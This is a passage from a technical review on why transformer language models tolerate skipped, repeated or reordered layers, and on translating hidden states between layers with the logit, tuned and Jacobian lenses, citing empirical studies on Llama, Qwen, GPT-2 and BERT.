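Replacing a single layer with its neighbour can do more damage than deleting it, as the previous section showed. To find out why the same holds for a whole span, Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama2-7B with five layers skipped and with copies of one layer in their place. The states kept the intact model's pattern of similarity when the layers were skipped, but drifted further apart at each repetition when copies replaced them. The copies also made the variance of the states behave abnormally in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that repetition pushes the state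 out of the space that the later layers can use.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose again that the layers write vectors of equal length $r$ at right angles to one another, now for a span of $M$ layers, and that each layer writes the same thing wherever it runs. Skipping the span leaves out all $M$ vectors, so the state ends up $r\sqrt{M}$ from where it should be. Filling the span with copies of the centre layer $c$ adds $M f_c$ instead of the sum of all the $f_i$, and the error has length

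$$\Big\lVert M f_c - \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i \Big\rVert = r\sqrt{M(M-1)}$$

For ten layers, that is $9.5r$ with the copies and $3.2r$ with the gap. The gap leaves out all ten layers' outputs, while the copies leave out nine and write the centre layer's output ten times instead of once. Real layers don't meet these assumptions exactly, since their outputs overlap and depend on the input, but the calculation gives the right ranking.

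### Running a whole block twice

In 2026, several reports claimed that repeating layers could improve a model. The blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a model that reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in mid-2024. Ng made it from Qwen2-72B by running a block of seven middle layers twice, without further training.

Ng chose the block by its results on a few hard maths questions and on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and says that he never optimized for the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The leaderboard was therefore a held-out test, although first place doesn't show how much of the model's score came from the repetition. In the forum post *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng, writing as dnhkng (2026), added that running a single layer twice did nothing and that longer blocks made the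 model worse. He took this as a sign that training produces "circuits" of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

He later repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He tried every contiguous block, 2,080 in all, on 16 maths questions and 16 emotional scenarios. The intact model scored 0.876 on the maths questions and 0.739 on the emotional scenarios. The best block was layers 24 to 34, and running it twice raised the maths score by 0.120 and the emotional score by 0.090.

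Sixteen questions is very few, so Ng retested 397 of the most promising configurations on 120 maths questions and 139 scenarios. Four blocks gave the best trade-off between score and added layers. The smallest, layer 33 alone, raised the maths score by 0.018 and the scenario score by 0.095. The largest, layers 26 to 33, raised them by 0.028 and 0.101. He also searched thousands of more elaborate combinations of several blocks, but the best of these did not improve scores enough to justify the extra layers.

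The gain on the scenarios looks substantial. The maths gain is about three questions out of 120, and all 120 are multiplications, square roots or cube roots. Ng also used the same questions to pick the four winners from 397 candidates and to calculate their final scores, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. Correcting for this would require a third set of questions.

The results for layer 33 fit poorly with the idea of circuits, since repeating this one layer provides most of the gain on the scenarios. They also show how unreliable the small sets were, because on the original 16 scenarios repeating any single layer gained at most 0.013. Ng thinks that a small core unit lies somewhere around layers 30 to 34 and that larger blocks merely add helpful context.

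*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* not only skipped blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B, as described in the previous section, but also ran each contiguous block twice, on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy the most. As with skipping, accuracy collapsed when the block extended across layer 6. A 36-layer model has 666 contiguous blocks, so the best one will look good partly by luck. The researchers treated the sweep as an informal first test.

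### A different program for each question

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, let the order of execution vary from question to question. They call a list of layers to run a "program". For each of a large set of maths questions, at five levels of difficulty, they searched for programs that led a frozen model to the right answer. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen3-8B got right:

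| Allowed changes | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 8.6 |
| Skipping | 67.1 | 18.7 |
| Repeating | 70.3 | 22.5 |
| Both | 92.4 | 44.2 |

The ranking was the same for all four models and at every level. For 34% of the questions that a model originally answered wrongly, a program with fewer steps than the normal pass gave the right answer.

These figures are upper bounds, because the search tries many programs per question and counts the question as solved if any of them gives the correct answer, which will sometimes happen by chance. To choose a program without knowing the answer, as practical use requires, Li and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, that reads only the text of the question. On Llama-3.2-3B, the router's first choice got 35.1% right on average, compared with 32.8% for one ordinary sampled answer. With five attempts each, the figures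 were 51.2% and 43.8%.

The cortical-areas paper reports an attempt to reproduce this on six models. Its search confirmed that repeating layers helps more than skipping them and that doing both helps most. The evidence for the router's gain was weaker. Li and colleagues had told the models to put the answer in a box, with the word ANSWER as a placeholder, and Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 44% of its responses. Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?", raised the intact model's accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%. With this prompt and the paper's own search, the router chose the normal order for every question on all six models. Under the original prompt, the router improved results only where it repaired the answer format, and a single fixed program repaired the format better. Some of the published gains remain unexplained, because Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE had no such format problem, yet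 their scores in the reproduction stayed below those that Li and colleagues report.

The fixed programs are the cleanest held-out test of whether one changed layer order can improve a model. For each level, the team chose the program that did best on 250 validation questions and tested it on 500 new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for the fixed programs is an average over three searches. Responses could be at most 50 tokens, except in the last row.

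| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, intact | 48.2 | 46.0 | 35.6 | 28.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed program | 48.2 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, intact | 63.2 | 51.6 | 38.2 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, fixed program | 64.9 | 62.0 | 47.3 | 33.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, intact, 512 tokens | 71.4 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 57.6 | 15.4 |

Qwen3-8B and the four smaller models in the study gained nothing overall. Qwen3-32B seems to have gained a lot, but the intact model often started writing out its reasoning and ran out of tokens before answering, while the fixed program made it answer immediately. When the team allowed 512 tokens, the intact model did better than the fixed program at every level.

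The five best programs for each level, ranked on one set of questions and tested on another, solved 43% of the questions between them, while five ordinary samples solved 37%. But the programs are brittle. When a program with more than one change corrected a wrong answer, undoing one of the changes broke the correction in 45 to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

In a further check on MMLU-Pro, the team searched for programs that corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, then shuffled the answer options. Accuracy with these programs fell below that of the intact model, which shuffling barely affected. The programs had mostly shifted the model towards a particular answer letter. One block used for all questions is less likely to benefit from such a shift than a program chosen for each question, but the gain from layers 18 to 22 should hold up under the same shuffle before anyone treats it as better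 reasoning.

### Why the results need not conflict

"Repetition" refers to two different methods. One replaces the other layers in a span with copies of the centre layer, so the same layer runs many times in a row. The other runs a block of layers twice and keeps all of them, so each layer still runs after its usual predecessor except at one point, where the output of the block's last layer goes back into its first.

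That junction is the only place where a layer gets an unfamiliar input. If hidden states are similar throughout the middle of the model, as the similarity matrices suggest, the junction may do little harm. Ng tested Qwen3.5-27B with a factual sentence and a line of verse, each in English and Chinese. From about layer 10 to layer 50, the hidden states for a sentence were closer to those for its translation than to those for the other sentence in the same language. Running blocks twice helped in roughly the same layers. Four inputs are too few to establish a link between the two findings, but such a link would be consistent with the collapse that occurs when a repeated block in Qwen3-8B extends across layer 6.

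The earlier rough calculation is consistent with this. If a block of ten layers writes the same vectors on its second pass, the state ends up $3.2r$ from its intact value, about a third of the distance that ten copies of one layer produce. Removing the block moves the state equally far in the opposite direction, while repeating it doubles everything the block normally writes. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how the later layers respond to the stronger signal.

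Results on whether repeating layers helps still conflict. Sun and colleagues also repeated layers of Llama2-7B two and three times, and the model stayed below its intact score. They used spans around the centre of the model, while Ng and the cortical-areas team tested every block and reported the best. This selection can't fully explain the conflict, since Ng's maths scores rose for a broad range of middle blocks, though only on 16 questions. The models and benchmarks also differ. The failure of the fixed programs doesn't settle the question either, because the search behind them changed at most four consecutive layers at a time, fewer than the seven and eleven layers in Ng's best blocks. Running Ng's full sweep on Llama2-7B, and scoring the best block on new questions from the benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used, would show whether the choice of block or the model explains the different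 results.

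## Why a transformer tolerates missing or misplaced layers

A model could survive the loss of a layer because the layer hardly changes the residual stream, because later layers compensate for the loss, or because other layers do much of the same work. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they differ in how much they imply about a shared format.

### The cost of a skip and of a swap

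A first-order Taylor expansion suggests why swapping two layers should do less damage than skipping one. (The derivation is a rough calculation for illustration and doesn't come from the literature.) Let $f$ and $g$ be two successive layers, each including its normalization, and let $x$ be the state that enters $f$. Skipping $f$ changes the output by

$$f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big) - g(x) \approx f + J_g f$$

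Here $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$, the matrix that maps a small change in the input of $g$ to the resulting change in its output. The vector $f$ is what the skipped layer would have written, and $J_g f$ is its effect on the output of $g$.

In a swap, both layers still write, so $f$ and $g$ themselves cancel. Only their influence on each other remains:

$$\big[g(x + f) - g(x)\big] - \big[f(x + g) - f(x)\big] \approx J_g f - J_f g$$

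These terms are small if the updates are small relative to the stream, because each layer normalizes its input, so a vector of a given length changes that input less when the stream is longer. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ each write a vector a tenth as long as the stream, and that changing a layer's normalized input by 10% changes its output by about 10%. Then $J_g f$ is about a hundredth as long as the stream. Skipping a layer changes the stream by roughly 10% of its length, and swapping the two layers changes it by at most 2%.

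For a span of ten layers, the expansion gives two such terms for every pair of layers in the wrong order. Reversing the span puts every pair in the wrong order, while shuffling it randomly does so for half of them on average. If the terms point in unrelated directions and each update's norm is less than about a third of the stream's, random order should do the least damage, followed by reversal and then skipping. Sun and colleagues found this ranking in Llama2-7B.

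Results from swapping neighbouring layers also fit this explanation. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbours produced a lower KL divergence than deleting a layer, which they took as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute. Garcia's figures for Qwen3-8B fit less well, since even the least damaging swap he tested scored worse than deleting layer 17. However, the swap figure is a KL divergence, while the deletion figure is a rise in cross-entropy on different text.

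### Layers that undo their predecessor's work

The expansion predicts that swapping layers changes the output little only if $J_g f$ is small, and in many models part of it is large enough to matter. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers write, over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly cancels the one before it. Layers further apart did not oppose each other, and GPT-2 and Phi lacked the pattern. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

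One experiment rescaled a layer's output before the next layer read it, to check that the next layer responds to it. Doubling the output made the next layer write more strongly against it. Removing the output made the next layer write partly in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the model.

They also computed the Jacobian of the next layer and looked at the fifty directions in which the predecessor had written most. The eigenvalues of the symmetrized Jacobian give the next layer's response along each direction. Where neighbours opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5, and elsewhere near 0. Putting these values into the expansion, and ignoring $J_f g$, gives the error along one direction for each unit that $f$ writes:

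| Eigenvalue | Error from skipping $f$ | Error from swapping $f$ and $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

With an eigenvalue of −1, the usual ranking reverses. Skipping $f$ does no harm, because $g$ would have erased what $f$ wrote, but swapping them does, because $g$ then runs too early to erase it. The fifty directions account for just over 15% of the variance of what a layer writes, so the reversal may not hold for the layer as a whole. It could still help explain the Qwen3-8B figures. One test would be to swap and delete the same pairs of layers in Llama 3 and compare the results with the Jacobians.

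Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this interpretation.

### How large the updates are

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on making language models faster, compared the hidden states of consecutive layers in seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models. The median cosine similarity between them was above 0.95, and in OPT-175B it was around 0.99 from the second layer on. The states were this similar because the residual stream vector was much longer than the vectors that attention and the MLP added to it. Even so, a layer has to add a vector at least 14% as long as the stream vector to bring the cosine down to 0.99, and at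 least 31% as long to bring it down to 0.95.

The first layer turned the state most, which fits the severe damage from deleting it.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length of each layer's update relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because, at the start of training, the stream grows with each layer while the updates have the same expected length, since each layer reads a normalized input. If the updates were at right angles to each other, an update would be 50% as long as the stream after four layers and 12.5% after 64. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights,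 discourages that. These effects don't explain why the drop is so sudden.

When a layer is missing, the next one still receives a fairly familiar input because each layer makes only a small update to the residual stream. This doesn't explain why the prediction survives, since the output head may be very sensitive to even a small update. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half, even though the later layers make smaller updates relative to the residual stream.

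When an update is missing, normalization also rescales the rest of the stream before later layers read it. If the missing update was at right angles to the rest of the stream and 14% as long, the rest appears 1% larger. If it pointed in the same direction as the rest, the next layer's input is unchanged, because normalization removes differences in overall scale. The stream itself is still shorter, so updates from later layers have a larger relative effect on it.

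### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured the importance of each attention layer and MLP in two ways. The direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the model's top token through the output head, with the normalization held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the output with one from a different prompt (resample ablation) and recompute all later layers.

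For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because the replacement also deprives later layers of input they use. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the top token's score by more than usual, and late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also predictable from the direct effect of the missing attention output, which explained 92% of the variance in the response at layer 23.

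Each attention part consists of several heads that work side by side. Earlier work had found backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla also repairs itself, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward a network for having backups.

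In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole attention layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for each Pythia model. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution that was removed.

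Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in this model, so the only thing that comes after those heads is the final normalization and the output head. Normalization turned out to be the cause. Let $s$ be the right token's score, $D$ the direct effect of the missing head, and $S$ and $S'$ the numbers by which normalization divides the state before and after the removal. If the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, the score changes by

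$$\Delta s = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)s - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the remaining contributions grow. With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what the head writes and erase less when the head is missing. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

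*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, while copy suppression, by which some heads lower the score of a token that earlier components have copied from the text, almost disappeared. Blocking only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not increase the backup heads' contribution, so the loss of that input alone doesn't trigger the increase.

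Deleting one component at a time can fail to reveal backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests two ways of finding eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking all heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more they mattered once the three main heads were gone raised the AUC to 0.94. Such backups may be one reason deleting three layers of GPT-2 Medium together did more damage than the summed damage from deleting each one alone.

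Studies of self-repair that measure direct effects have found compensating components only in late layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this is because direct effects become less reliable further from the output head. Patrawala and colleagues compared layer outputs without using the output head and saw the strongest compensation in earlier layers. They caution that removing a layer's whole contribution creates states that never occur in normal use, and that the model's response may be unrelated to the correction they found in intact models.

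### Iterative refinement

Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections let training build many parallel, shallow subnetworks whose contributions combine to determine the output, so no single path is essential. A related idea, iterative refinement, is that each layer slightly adjusts the hidden state towards a better prediction. If a layer is missing, the next one continues from a slightly worse state.

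Csordás and colleagues tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed, taking the largest change over all tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later outputs a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. They then skipped layers only on earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

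At about the same depth, the logit lens prediction starts to approach the final one, and layer outputs begin to align with the residual stream instead of opposing it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the next-token probabilities. If so, $J_g f$ is small there, which makes the layers easy to reorder, though they are still needed. Layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B fit this description, since swapping them does little harm but neither can replace the other.

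Refinement describes the first half of the model less well. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, they found scattered pairs, some far apart, in which the earlier layer had a strong direct effect on the later one. In these pairs, the later layer seems to use the earlier layer's result as a step in a calculation, rather than making an independent contribution to the output.

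If a model composes its answer step by step, it should use more of its layers for harder questions. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a "depth score", the average layer position, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small shift. But the result counts against the idea that reordering layers harms maths most because maths needs a longer chain of them.

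They also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. For every pair of layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller one's. The error was generally lowest between layers at the same relative depth, such as those halfway through each model. They interpret this to mean that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more and smaller steps. That would explain why deeper models tolerate the loss of a layer better. But they measured reconstruction error, not downstream loss, so what the maps failed to predict could include computations that only the larger model performs.

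### Layer diversity

If layers vote, the vote benefits from disagreement. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, express this as an equation. With the normalization held fixed, each token's final score is a sum of contributions $u_i$ from the embedding, the attention parts and the MLPs. Dividing by their number $n$ gives the average $\bar{u}$ and doesn't change which token wins. If $\hat{u}$ is the ideal value, then

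$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{u} - u_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\bar{u} - u_i)^2$$

The left side is the error of the vote, which equals the average error of the individual contributions minus their diversity, meaning how far they spread around their own average. Suppose the ideal value is 1 and two contributions are 0 and 2. Each has an error of 1, but their diversity is also 1, so the vote is exactly right. If both contributions were 2, each would still have an error of 1, but there would be no diversity, so the vote would also have an error of 1. This also helps explain why copies of the centre layer do so much harm, because they replace different contributions with similar ones.

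Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that, if the layers' contributions are independent given the right answer, each additional layer adds less new information than the last. Removing any one layer from a deep model would then lose little information. The assumption is strong, because real layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input.

Their experiments only partly support the theory. Across eight language tasks, accuracy correlated closely with the combined error but only moderately with diversity, and the pattern changed from task to task. They also compared small MobileLLM models with versions trained to run the same layers repeatedly. In the 125-million-parameter model, repeating layers cut diversity from 12.2 to 1.8, but average accuracy fell only from 46.3% to 45.6%. Both versions scored close to chance on several tasks, so the comparison is a weak test of whether diversity matters.

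### What each explanation implies about a common format

Tolerance that comes from small updates is very weak evidence of a common format. If every layer in a model read and wrote its own private set of coordinates, no layer would affect any other. $J_g f$ and $J_f g$ would both be zero and the layers could run in any order, even though no two layers would share any content. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B are nearly independent, which is compatible with a similar arrangement, except that they all have to write in a form the output head can read.

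Self-repair gives a little more evidence that layers share directions. When one attention layer compensates for another, both must be able to raise the same token's score, so they share at least the directions that the output head uses for that token. The part of the repair that comes from normalization doesn't imply any shared directions. Correction between neighbouring layers is better evidence, because a layer that erases part of the previous layer's output must write along the same directions with the opposite sign. But Patrawala and colleagues found this only between adjacent layers.

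The strongest evidence would be layers with interchangeable functions, where replacing one layer with another does clearly less damage than removing it. There is little sign of this so far. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a layer with its closest match does only slightly less damage than deleting a middle layer, and the two results again use different metrics. In Llama2-7B, replacing layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than removing them. The tolerance of frozen models therefore seems to come more from small, partly independent updates than from interchangeable layers.

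## Translating one layer's states into another's within a model

A frozen model can tolerate missing or reordered layers even if its layers share no content. A more direct test of a common format is to feed one layer's hidden state to something built for another layer, such as the output head or a probe. Within one model, this may work without any map (equivalently, with the identity map). If that fails, the next option is an affine stitch between the two layers.

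If the identity map works, both layers keep the content in question along the same directions. Part of this success is expected, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. If only an affine map works, the earlier state contains the content in a different arrangement, or the map performs some of the later layers' computation. If neither works, the earlier state may lack the content or hold it in a form that no affine map can convert. The content may also be stored at other token positions, which the map doesn't take as input.

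### The logit lens

For the hidden state $h_l$ of an earlier layer, the logit lens prediction is

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output head. The result is the same as deleting every layer after $l$. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* recounts.

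That paper also lists models on which the logit lens works badly, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. On a sample text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the input token.

The lens can also be biased towards certain tokens. To measure this, the researchers averaged its probability for each token over a large amount of text and computed the KL divergence from the model's own averages. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits.

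One cause of bias is a constant that later layers always add. Ignoring normalization, suppose the output head uses the first coordinate as the score of "dog" and the second as the score of "the", and later layers always subtract 4 from the second. An early state of $(2, 5)$ then becomes $(2, 1)$, and the model predicts "dog". The logit lens leaves out the subtraction and predicts "the", as it will for almost any text. Adding the fixed vector $(0, -4)$ to the early state corrects the prediction.

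A constant can't correct every difference between layers. In Pythia 12B, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which measures how the coordinates vary together, changes gradually with depth. In many models it also changes sharply at the final layer, so the output head may decode earlier states incorrectly.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with an affine map for each layer, called a translator:

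$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens prediction:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l)\big]$$

The target is the model's own output, not the true next token, so a translator can't lower its loss by learning facts that the model hasn't learned. Each translator starts as the identity map and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains translators the same way for the newer models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

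The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across all the model families in the original study, which included models of up to 20 billion parameters. It was also far less biased. A further comparison used "prediction depth", the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Questions that Pythia 12B took longer to learn in training should need more layers. With the tuned lens, prediction depth and learning time correlated positively on all eleven tasks, and more strongly than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

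A translator might rely on information that the model itself does not use. To test this, the researchers searched for the directions with the most influence on the lens's output, then replaced the hidden state's component along each direction with its average and ran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

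They also applied each translator of Pythia 12B at layers other than its own. Cross-entropy rose only slightly for nearby layers and more for layers whose covariance matrices differed more (rank correlation −0.78 between the rise and the similarity of the matrices). The format therefore changes slowly enough for neighbouring layers to use nearly the same translator. Cross-entropy rose more when a translator from a layer with outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

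### Linear shortcuts between any two layers

The tuned lens always maps to the end of the model. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted maps between every pair of layers. For a source layer $i$ and a later target layer $j$, they chose the matrix $A$ that minimizes the reconstruction error

$$\sum_s \lVert A\,h_i^{(s)} - h_j^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

over 9,000 sentences $s$ from Wikipedia, with one random token from each. The map is linear, with no added vector. Ordinary linear regression finds it, which takes much less computation than training a tuned lens.

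In a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, the fitted matrices predicted the target states better than the identity map did. In BERT the identity map failed completely between most layers. The researchers also tested token predictions by mapping states to the last layer and applying the output head. They measured Precision@k, which is how often the top token from the mapped state is among the intact model's top $k$ tokens.

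In the early layers of GPT-2, the fitted map reached a Precision@1 of 28 to 45%, a Precision@5 of 52 to 74% and a Precision@10 of 62 to 82%. Up to layer 44, its Precision@1 was more than 20 percentage points higher than the identity map's. The advantage also appeared in smaller versions of GPT-2 and BERT. Maps fitted on news sentences instead of Wikipedia, or the reverse, lost 5.5 to 8% of their precision in GPT-2 and almost none in BERT.

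Some of the success at early layers doesn't depend on the layers sharing a format. The embedding of "San" contains nothing about the rest of the text, but a linear map can still learn that "Francisco" often comes next. The precision at early layers therefore partly measures how well a single token predicts the next one.

A stronger test is to map a state to a middle layer and run later layers on the result. Yom Din and colleagues alternated between running a few layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 normally and skipping the next few with a fitted matrix. Some of these schemes gave better precision than running the same number of layers and then jumping to the end. So the layers after a jump can use mapped states, at least well enough to improve the prediction.

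They also replaced one kind of component at a time in the later layers with linear maps. Replacing attention did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the normalization steps. Since these maps treat each token separately, the later layers of GPT-2 seem to need little new information from other tokens for most predictions. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found when they skipped late layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

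In practice, such maps are used for early exit, in which a model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction is confident enough. Linear maps let the model skip a few late layers, but most of the network still has to run. When Yom Din and colleagues required 95% agreement with the full model, GPT-2 skipped an average of 3.3 of its 24 layers with the fitted maps and 1.4 with the identity map. For BERT the figures were 4.8 and 3.5.

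### How far a translator is from the identity

It is tempting to measure how much the format drifts by how much a translator differs from the identity matrix. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a reason not to. They restricted the translator to the identity plus a correction of low rank $r$:

$$A_l = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_l C_l$$

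Here $C_l$ reduces the hidden state to $r$ numbers, $B_l$ expands them back to full width, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has width 768, the average KL divergence from the model's output was 0.80 with a rank-8 translator, 0.60 with a rank-64 translator and 0.54 with an unrestricted one.

A correction in 64 dimensions does nearly as well as a full matrix, but the full matrices were not close to low rank. Their best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of the correction's squared size, and cutting the last layer's translator down to rank 64 raised its KL divergence by 54%. Training at rank 64 from the start, however, ended within 7% of the full translator. So very different matrices can translate about equally well, because they only have to agree on states that the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. A large correction therefore doesn't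 prove that the format has changed a lot.

The first layers were the hardest to translate. At layer 0, the rank-64 lens agreed with the full lens on the top token only 57% of the time, compared with 89% at the last layer. The full lens's output was also furthest from the model's output at layer 0. The smaller, low-rank translators allowed Pettyjohn and colleagues to train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream.

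### Translating a state or predicting its future

A trained lens can also predict an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a text ends with "The capital of France is", and a middle layer holds the features "France" and "capital" but no layer has yet computed the answer. A translator can learn from its training text to raise the score of "Paris" for the "France" feature and the scores of all capitals for the "capital" feature, so the lens predicts "Paris".

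The Jacobian lens avoids training on predictions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to a hidden state changes the final hidden states at the same token and all later ones. They average this over token positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

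The Jacobian lens applies the final normalization and the output head to $J_l h_l$. Considering only effects on the same token, $J_l$ is the identity plus the average response of all the later layers, and dropping that response gives the logit lens. Averaging over many contexts weakens steps that later layers take only in some contexts, such as looking up a capital. According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, the Jacobian lens paper notes that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations.

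The Jacobian lens still approximates nonlinear layers with a single matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates this matrix to the best linear readout of future outputs and works out how the two differ when hidden states don't follow a normal distribution or later layers are nonlinear.

On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the layers and then became coherent. When the model counted to five, for example, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readout, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the coherent range as 38 to 92% of the model's depth.

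The noise in the early layers contrasts with the precision that Yom Din and colleagues got from early layers of GPT-2. The models differ, but one would expect this contrast if word statistics explain part of the trained maps' success on early layers. A good score for an affine map is therefore better evidence that a state is useful for prediction than that it shares a format with later states.

### What BERT's output layer can read

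The same model can give opposite results for different kinds of content. BERT learns to fill in masked words, and its output layer receives only the final hidden states during training. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave BERT complete sentences and applied the output layer to every hidden layer without any map. In BERT-base and most versions of ALBERT, a related model, the output layer recovered over 80% of the input tokens from most middle layers. It did worse on the initial embeddings and on BERT-large.

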